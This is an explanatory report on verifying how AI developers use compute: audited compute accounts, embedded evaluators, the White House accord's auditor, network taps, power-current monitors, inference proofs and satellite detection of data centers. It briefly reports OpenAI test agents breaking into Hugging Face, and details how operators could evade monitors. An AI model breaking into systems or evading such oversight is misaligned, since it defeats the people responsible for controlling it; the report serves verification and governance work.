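Affiliates and suppliers are harder to account for. In the running example, suppose the developer publishes that it uses 20% of its chips, or 20,000 of 100,000, for capabilities work, and the affiliate uses all 50,000 of its leased chips for capabilities research for the developer. The group as a whole then uses 70,000 of its 150,000 chips, or about 47%, for capabilities work. An auditor who examined only the developer's log would find every entry correct.

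Dean and Larsen worry most about two risks that can arise without explicit deception, the misclassification of capabilities work and external compute. Lifland's essay gives two examples of how part of a company's research can happen outside the company. Outsiders could use the company's public model for AI research and pass the results back, and the log would show only a paying customer. Or the company's own researchers could do their work with a competitor's model, which runs on the competitor's chips.

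A company's accounts can omit research compute without anyone lying. A manager whose team has reached its compute limit may buy a finished dataset from a contractor instead of generating one in-house. The purchase is legal, may be cheaper, and moves the GPU-hours into the contractor's accounts. Once a company has a target for its internal share, many such decisions can make the figure look better without slowing research. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly state that the company does not do research in this way. Someone would then have to ask the purchasing department before signing. To test the statement, the auditor would also need contracts and invoices, which a database of GPU-hours does not contain.

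### The claim of a 6% error

The paper that proposes the basic method says the method could not verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to distort the figures. A supplement on robust auditing argues that additional measures could limit error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure".

They do not say in their summary of the claim what the 6% is a percentage of, and this matters a lot. If a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents reports a capabilities share of 20% and the error is 6% of all its compute, 6,000 chips could be in the wrong category and the true share could be 26%. If the error is 6% of the reported capabilities figure, it is 1,200 chips and the true share is at most about 21%.

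Either would be accurate enough to distinguish a company at 66% from one at 20%, but might not be accurate enough to enforce a tight cap, such as the 10% Lifland mentions as an example. On the first reading, a company that reported 10% might really be at 16%. The absolute amounts also matter, because 6,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold.

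The claim assumes that companies have adopted the logging and that auditors can apply the extra measures. The 6% is an estimate, not an error rate measured in practice, because nobody has built the system. A week before the proposal appeared, Lifland still described what companies could do "once VCAD has been set up". A trial would be fairly simple to design, since a company could deliberately mislabel some jobs, keep others out of the log, and see how many GPU-hours its auditor failed to find.

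### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two months before this proposal, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a different kind of access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

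The two companies also promised independence, and negotiations over what that meant began almost immediately. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

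Anthropic has since carried out much of its pledge. Reuters' October 15 article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matched that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question in public. Two other evaluators were at an earlier stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was to test models.

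METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. These exceptions may be tolerable in a general review of safety practices, but two of them would weaken an audit of compute. Without customer data, an auditor will struggle to confirm that work logged as serving customers really does so, or that it doesn't feed into training. And if "architecture" includes the number of parameters, the auditor can't use the standard formula to check how much compute a training run used.

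OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). *AI #197*, from the newsletter thezvi, reported that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

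Financial ties can weaken the independence of these arrangements. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. The Illinois ban on financial ties covers only statutory auditors, not evaluators a company invites voluntarily. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

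### The auditor in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed a document on AI safety at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord commits each company to four layers of control. Internal systems monitor the models, an internal team checks those systems, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

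The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the full text of the accord reproduced by thezvi. These controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The text does not mention compute. It sets no deadline for a company to appoint its auditor, does not require anyone to publish the findings, and does not specify how much access the auditor gets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic already have more definite rights than the accord gives auditors, and Anthropic could presumably name one of them as its auditor.

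The newsletter expects companies to comply because the steps are simple. It also cites a reason for caution about the last step. OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the newsletter, the committee either was not kept informed or failed to act.

Auditing a company's compute accounts avoids much of the difficulty of evaluating its models. Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often can't predict how a system will behave outside the test setting, and that evaluation gets less accurate as systems grow more complex. An auditor who knows the number of chips and the hours in a fortnight can calculate the total chip-hours and notice if some are missing from the accounts, without predicting how a model will behave.

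### Affiliates, contractors and investors

The differences in reach are easiest to see side by side. The column on METR reflects the terms that Reuters reported.

| | VCAD (proposed) | METR at Anthropic | White House accord's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Shares of compute by use | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether safety controls work |
| Rented capacity | Covered if the company uses it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
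| Affiliates | Depends on who counts as the company | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Contractors | The company states that it does no research through outside compute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Investors and lenders | Not covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Status | No company known to have adopted it | In place since October 2026 | Voluntary, with no deadline |

METR may see more than these terms suggest. In November, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quoted a METR report on how far Anthropic has automated its research. METR wrote that it could "confidently determine" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025. That conclusion required some evidence of how Anthropic's training compute grew, and the report does draw on data that aren't public. This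 is an example of outsiders using private compute data to test a claim. But METR was trying to explain the pace of research, not to take an inventory, and a growth rate can be accurate for all the compute in a company's records and still leave out an affiliate's cluster.

Cloud companies that rent out chips keep their own records of how many chips each customer had and for how long. An auditor could use these records as an independent check on the developer's log, much as the IAEA compares an exporter's report with an importer's. Neither the accord nor the reported terms for METR provide for this. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, attended the White House meeting but did not visibly sign the accord.

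None of the three arrangements would show who pays for the compute. The "user" in Dean and Larsen's log is an employee or an account, which doesn't show whether a shareholder, a bank or a chip supplier extending credit financed the hardware. Including the compute shares in financial disclosures would inform investors about the company's compute, but it wouldn't show the public who the investors are. The compute figures could also have gaps if the company reported only on the businesses in its consolidated accounts, since these may exclude a separate company that owns a data center.

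## Checking the work done inside a declared data center

An audit of compute accounts starts from logs that the company writes itself, so an auditor who suspects the logs needs evidence that the company can't edit afterwards. Two papers led by Naci Cankaya describe how to get that evidence from a data center's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a device that fingerprints all data entering or leaving a data center. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, describes a complete system that uses such devices to check what the chips computed.

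The draft assumes a hard case, an agreement between the United States and China. The operator may want to cheat with its government's help, and the verifier, a rival government, may want to steal the operator's models. Neither trusts electronics made by the other. Cankaya wants a system that fits existing AI hardware and takes weeks or months to deploy, but nobody has yet built the whole system. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million.

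He also asks for much more detailed evidence than the published shares of compute that Dean and Larsen propose. He thinks totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, can't expose a determined cheat. He wants records that identify every pass of data through a model.

### Recording the traffic

The two sides first draw a boundary around a group of chips, so that all communication crosses it on known cables. For inference, the boundary can enclose as few as several hundred chips. For training, it may have to enclose a whole cluster, because chips that train the same model constantly exchange large amounts of data.

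Each cable then gets a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through the cable. Taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its trading traffic. Taps in an AI data center would record users' requests, the model's replies, files moving in and out, and a lot of routine management traffic.

The tap reduces each batch of traffic to a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from its hash. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator stores the data and writes a manifest that explains what the hashes represent, for instance that one range of them is the reply to a particular request. The hashes commit the operator to all the records before the verifier chooses which to check,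 so the operator can't replace one without causing a mismatch.

The Oxford device also overwrites the fields in network messages that software can fill with arbitrary values, which stops either side from hiding information there. The new values have to be unpredictable, and neither side may choose them alone. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

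Taps at the boundary do not record the calculations themselves. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent covert work, and say it is meant to make it infeasible to send the results out through the tapped cables. An undeclared training run whose results stayed inside the boundary could leave no discrepancy in the traffic records.

### What a random sample can establish

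Recomputing every record would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. The formula for Dean and Larsen's sample of research projects applies here too. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

A single check lands on a true record with probability 1 − f, and all k checks do so with probability (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The verifier therefore catches at least one false record about 95% of the time. The formula gives these chances for other samples:

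| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million, and monitoring takes relatively less effort as data centers grow. But even a small percentage of a large fleet's work is a lot of computing. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a violation involving 0.1% of them would cover 17 million requests. A single day's sample of 300 would probably miss a violation of that size, but ten days of such samples would catch it with 95% probability.

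The result assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will pick and that every check detects any flaw in the record. If a check detects a false record only half the time, 300 checks catch a 1% violation with a probability of about 78%. The formula also counts records rather than chip time. One false record of a long training job could matter more than a million false records of short answers, so a verifier would do better to sample in proportion to compute, as Dean and Larsen do. Most importantly, the records must be complete, because no sample can include work that left no record.

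Honest errors can also cause false alarms. If one true record in a thousand fails its check because of a hardware fault, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A verifier that excuses every mismatch as a malfunction lets a cheat pass off violations as faults, but if it treats every bug as a treaty violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for its typical false alarms before relying on it, and to agree on steps for investigating any other alarms. He leaves those steps, which are partly political, for others to design.

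### Recomputing the work

To check a record, the operator feeds the stored data into a small, isolated cluster inside its data center. Cankaya would put at least three separate computers there, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer confirms that the data match the hash, repeats the computation with the declared model, and checks whether the work followed the rules. The cluster releases a verdict only if the computers agree.

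If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check outright. A result that can't be reproduced is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied about the work, described its settings wrongly or had a fault. Both a failure to reproduce the result and a disagreement among the three computers lead to an investigation.

Checking AI work takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to verify fully. Cankaya works around this by dividing the job between a fast, untrusted chip and a simple, trusted device. The device sends the chip the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't just copy that answer. The device then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer.

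Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round numbers after each step, and the order of the steps affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word in the output.

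Cankaya argues that five facts are enough to reproduce the rounding: the type of chip, the model's exact weights (its trained parameters), how the operator split the job across chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes during inference, and it is a single number to log. He has demonstrated the approach in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but has not optimized it for speed.

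### Keeping the operator's secrets

Weights, code and customers' conversations are worth stealing, and the verifier in this design may be a hostile state. This data therefore never leaves the data center, even encrypted. The verifier's equipment in the taps and the isolated cluster has to handle some of it unencrypted, so the operator needs to know exactly what that equipment sends out.

An optical splitter, a simple piece of glass, divides the light in a fiber so that both sides receive the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. The operator also receives and re-emits the signal with its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator did not alter the message. Both sides can examine these parts under a microscope,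 so neither has to trust the other's processors.

The verdict itself reveals very little. By default the verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about and confirmation that there was no problem. A failed check still reveals one bit of information, so the parties would also agree to limit the number of unexplained failures.

If this works, it removes one obstacle to auditing compute accounts, the lack of access to customer data that limits METR at Anthropic. In Cankaya's system, a program could examine the data inside the isolated cluster without any outsider reading them. Some judgments would still be hard to automate, such as whether a conversation shows a prohibited use. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors for these, but lists making them resistant to manipulation as an unsolved problem.

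### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Sampling tests existing records. Unrecorded work should appear in compute accounting as chip time that is neither declared work nor idle time.

Suppose a group of 256 chips has 6,144 chip-hours available in a day. Rerunning a sample of the recorded work suggests that the declared work needed 4,300 chip-hours, and the operator claims that the chips were idle for another 1,500. That leaves 344 chip-hours, or 5.6% of the total, unexplained.

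Cankaya only sketches this step. He expects repeated computations to show how heavily the declared work used the chips. The verifier could then compare that with a simulation of the hardware. The estimate would have to be very accurate, because an error of 5% across 100,000 H100-equivalents could hide the work of 5,000, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold in 90 days.

A memory wipe can provide separate evidence of idle time. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that returns them all quickly has no room left for an undeclared model. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of the random data is missing, 300 requests will probably include at least one missing piece.

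The speed of the response matters because the machine might otherwise fetch the answers from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. The gap is measurable in principle, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's. Amodo Design, an engineering company that hosts specially instrumented GPUs for security research, has run memory-wiping experiments that Cankaya describes as early-stage.

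He estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes. A 30-minute wipe once a week would use about 0.3% of the group's time. Wiping storage drives would take hours. A wipe establishes only what the machine held at that moment, so the verifier would need other evidence of what ran before and after.

### Measuring a chip's supply current

Monitoring electricity offers a continuous check on both idle time and declared work. The pattern of current a chip draws depends on what it is doing, and a sensor clamped around the supply cable can measure it without touching the software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not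 been trained on. It was less accurate on some disguised training, although a second test recovered most of the lost accuracy.

That method needs examples of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a monitor that is trained only on declared work and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 while it ran a small, 168-million-parameter model or sat idle. The recordings included ordinary training and training disguised in five ways.

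The monitor splits the current into five-second windows and scores how unusual each is relative to a reference recording of declared work. A separate recording of declared work sets the threshold for flagging a window, and an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are flagged.

With a complete reference, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing prohibited training, including disguised training. Kimpson then ran it on a separate test day, when 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The 99.9% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from recordings he also used to develop the method.

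In 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, the monitor raised one false alarm, which came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too short to establish a false-alarm rate. Seeing no alarms in that time is still compatible with a true rate of about six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many at full scale, because 100,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce about 11,000 an hour. A verifier might respond only when many chips raised alarms together, since frontier training uses thousands at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip with one sensor.

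The monitor's main weakness is the reference recording. If the verifier forgets to include idle time, the failure is obvious because the monitor stays in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training, and nobody notices the failure because declared work raises no alarms.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one of Kimpson's trials, the threshold recording included idle time but the reference did not. The resulting monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. A test with known training would have exposed the fault, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training windows while a working one flagged them all. But Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor can pass this test and still miss other training. He recommends that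 verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and use test workloads that resemble the declared work.

An alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model, because the monitor also raised alarms for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared software unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not settle it. Detecting any undeclared work may be enough for an agreement that requires operators to declare everything. But a cloud company's customers run thousands of different programs, and recording a reference for each one could be impractical. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with longer lists of references.

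### Proofs of individual answers

A cryptographic proof could replace the isolated cluster. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the private data that went into it. The operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without giving a verifier's device access to the model.

Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Anthropic built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that takes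 about 39 minutes to prepare, and can then attach a proof to each answer.

A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on a processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds with a single thread, and needs no GPU. One H100 produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

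Proving still takes a lot of GPU time, roughly 70 to 95 times as much as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same prompts. The ratio would be lower if the comparison also included the GPU time needed to write replies. An operator could prove only a sample of requests. Proving one in 10,000 would add at most about 1% to the GPU time spent processing prompts.

Cankaya makes a similar calculation with zkLLM, an older system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 of his fleet's 200,000 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. If the trend zkLLM measured continues that far, a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs to give the same confidence.

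A bigger problem than cost is that FlashProve does not prove what providers normally run. It covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and usually some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest provider running its usual software would therefore fail an exact check. A looser scoring rule permits some differences but gives weaker assurance about which model produced the reply.

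FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens of context and to models that, like Maverick, use only some of their parameters for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match.

Other researchers are working on the mismatch. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets the provider run its normal software, then proves random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, it guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work about 6.6 times. Song, an independent researcher, tested full proofs mainly on small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU. *Sable* (2026)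 instead proves every rounding step. For some models, it takes about as much work per parameter as FlashProve, but it does not yet hide the weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois told a workshop that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

As Song points out, even a perfect proof of this kind would show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. A company could prove that every answer it sold was computed correctly and still use half its chips for undeclared work. Proofs therefore help test whether declared work is correct, but finding undeclared work still depends on taps, compute accounting and physical sensors.

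### Guarantees built into the chips

Chips could in principle report on their own work. Some processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the code running inside it. Cankaya and colleagues also list proposals for tamper-proof enclosures and for components that would monitor a chip's memory traffic. Such hardware would observe the computation directly, whereas a network tap records only the data going in and out.

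A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's keys, software and factory. Cankaya cites research in which changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon created a fault without adding any components, making it nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He notes that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. New AI chips also take years to develop, and the millions already installed would lack the feature.

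These objections are strongest between rival states. A regulator in California or Brussels might reasonably trust Nvidia's signature when checking an ordinary company, and doing so would be faster than building a network of taps and isolated clusters. The regulator would still need another method for chips that don't support the feature. Song says the protected system is built for particular GPUs and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

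### What engineers still have to solve

The taps work only if the operator can explain almost everything that leaves the monitored area. Much of the traffic has nothing to do with running a model, and Cankaya leaves open how feasible it would be to account for it all. He also does not know what mix of traffic a real AI data center produces. His cost estimate assumes the total is at most about a hundred times the traffic that serves users.

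The operator also has to store the evidence for as long as the agreement requires, or be able to regenerate it exactly. Services that stream their replies wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to Cankaya and colleagues. So a billion output tokens sent one at a time would take up about 200 gigabytes, not counting prompts or files.

Some of the equipment does not exist yet. The most advanced device for cleaning network traffic that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and he thinks a treaty would need purpose-built circuits. For training, taps may have to work on the much faster cables between chips, and Amodo Design is testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, which is little compared with the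 cost of the hardware it would monitor. Proving that the gateway withstands a hostile government would take longer.

The system would also need inspectors or cameras to watch who enters, what they touch and whether the cables stay in place, and sensors to check for communication that bypasses the taps. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep any such hidden channel below a few thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate it. He leaves it to future tests to measure how much prohibited work an operator could do with so little communication.

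### Whether monitoring pushes work elsewhere

Monitoring this thorough could move the most worrying work to sites without it. A developer planning a prohibited training run would avoid a data center with taps on every cable, and an honest developer might avoid it too if it feared leaks or disliked the cost. This would leave the verifier with detailed records of harmless work and fewer records of other work.

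One reply is that a developer that can't use its 100,000 declared chips for a prohibited run must find others, and buying the same number of H100s would cost another $3 billion. The extra chips would also need buildings, electricity and staff, which investigators could find. Without checks at declared sites, the developer could use the hardware it already had. Cheap and discreet monitoring also gives honest operators less reason to leave, which is why Cankaya emphasizes cost and confidentiality so strongly.

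These replies work better against secret construction than against leasing, because a developer that rents chips abroad doesn't have to build anything. If only one country requires taps, its developers can rent elsewhere at the market price. An agreement among the main countries with large data centers would leave them fewer places to rent, but it would have to cover the data centers' customers as well as their owners.

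### Chips outside the monitored site

Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared chips "fully outside of the scope" of their work, and the other methods don't cover them either. A current sensor measures only the cable it is attached to, a memory wipe tests only a machine the verifier can reach, and a FlashProve proof covers only an answer the provider has chosen to prove. None of these methods would identify who paid for the hardware, because a chip draws the same current whoever financed it.

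In the running example, the affiliate's 50,000 leased chips would not affect any result at the developer's two data centers. The taps there might provide a clue if the developer moved a model or large dataset between its own sites and the leased one, because the taps would record the transfer and the manifest would have to explain it. If the affiliate trained its model entirely on the leased chips, with data from another source, the declared sites would hold no trace of it.

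## Finding undeclared data centers by satellite and power use

Even if the affiliate's 50,000 leased chips leave no trace at the developer's own sites, they have to be in a building that needs tens of megawatts of electricity and a way to get rid of the heat. A monitor can look for that building without the developer's cooperation. The most detailed public attempt to find AI data centers from outside is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. The companies it studies mostly don't try to hide, so its results show how well the method works under fairly easy conditions.

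### How analysts find and confirm a site

Analysts usually learn of a data center from other sources before they look for it in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media, commercial databases and the group's earlier list of chip clusters. They learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, for example, from The New York Times. Requests for electricity are another source. The American grid operator MISO reported on planned new loads in 2024, many of which were large data centers.

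Such a source may name only a county. The analysts then search free satellite images for newly cleared land and buy sharper images of the promising places. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites they weren't looking for, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while searching an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center.

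From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or factory, but the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a nearby electrical substation usually identifies it. Permits can supply details that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the generators to be installed. The application may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to keep everything running.

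Repeated images also help analysts tell when a site starts operating. At a Huawei complex in Inner Mongolia, they judged that one building was running because it was structurally complete, its spinning fans had left colored streaks in the image, and there were cars outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports water vapor above some cooling towers on another building, a sign that those towers were still in use.

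### From cooling equipment to a number of chips

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of a site's cooling system indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The next step is

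IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

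Getting from power to chips requires an estimate of what each chip draws together with its share of the servers and network. An H100 alone uses up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's general multiplier of 1.74 for the other equipment gives about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or 122 MW for 100,000. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total nearer 150 MW. A round figure between the two is 1.3 kilowatts, so that

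number of chips = 130,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts per chip = 100,000

Product specifications suggest that a data center's real cooling capacity can be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact for the two sites where it had the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so the good fit is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would otherwise be. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

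The type of chip matters about as much. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 on 170 MW, because its chips do less computing per watt. The table applies these ratios and error margins to a site with an estimated 130 MW of IT power.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents |
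|---|---|
| Power estimate exact, all chips H100s | 100,000 |
| Power estimate wrong by up to a factor of 1.4, all chips H100s | 71,000 to 140,000 |
| Power estimate wrong by up to a factor of 2, all chips H100s | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Power estimate exact, chips as at Colossus 2 | 153,000 |
| Power estimate exact, chips as at Huawei's site | 62,000 |

An inspector relying only on this estimate could not tell whether an operator that declared 100,000 H100-equivalents had left out another 50,000. The method works much better for finding a large site that nobody has declared.

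Analysts can also misread the equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Other evidence helps catch such mistakes. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and settled on 147 MW. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses floor area to predict a site's power capacity where no figure is available, but warns that images may be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

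### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks companies' statements about two data centers against overhead images. The study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's methods, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's hub.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the data center company Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days before that announcement shows the foundations still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of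 2025, but later moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

The second site is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, where three substations are visible. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third is about as large as the 150 MW substation, which suggests a similar capacity, and the utility later confirmed that xAI had requested another 150 MW. The estimate based on cooling equipment was much less precise, at between about 200 and 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

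The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs from a commissioned flight in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Satellite images could also have shown them. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

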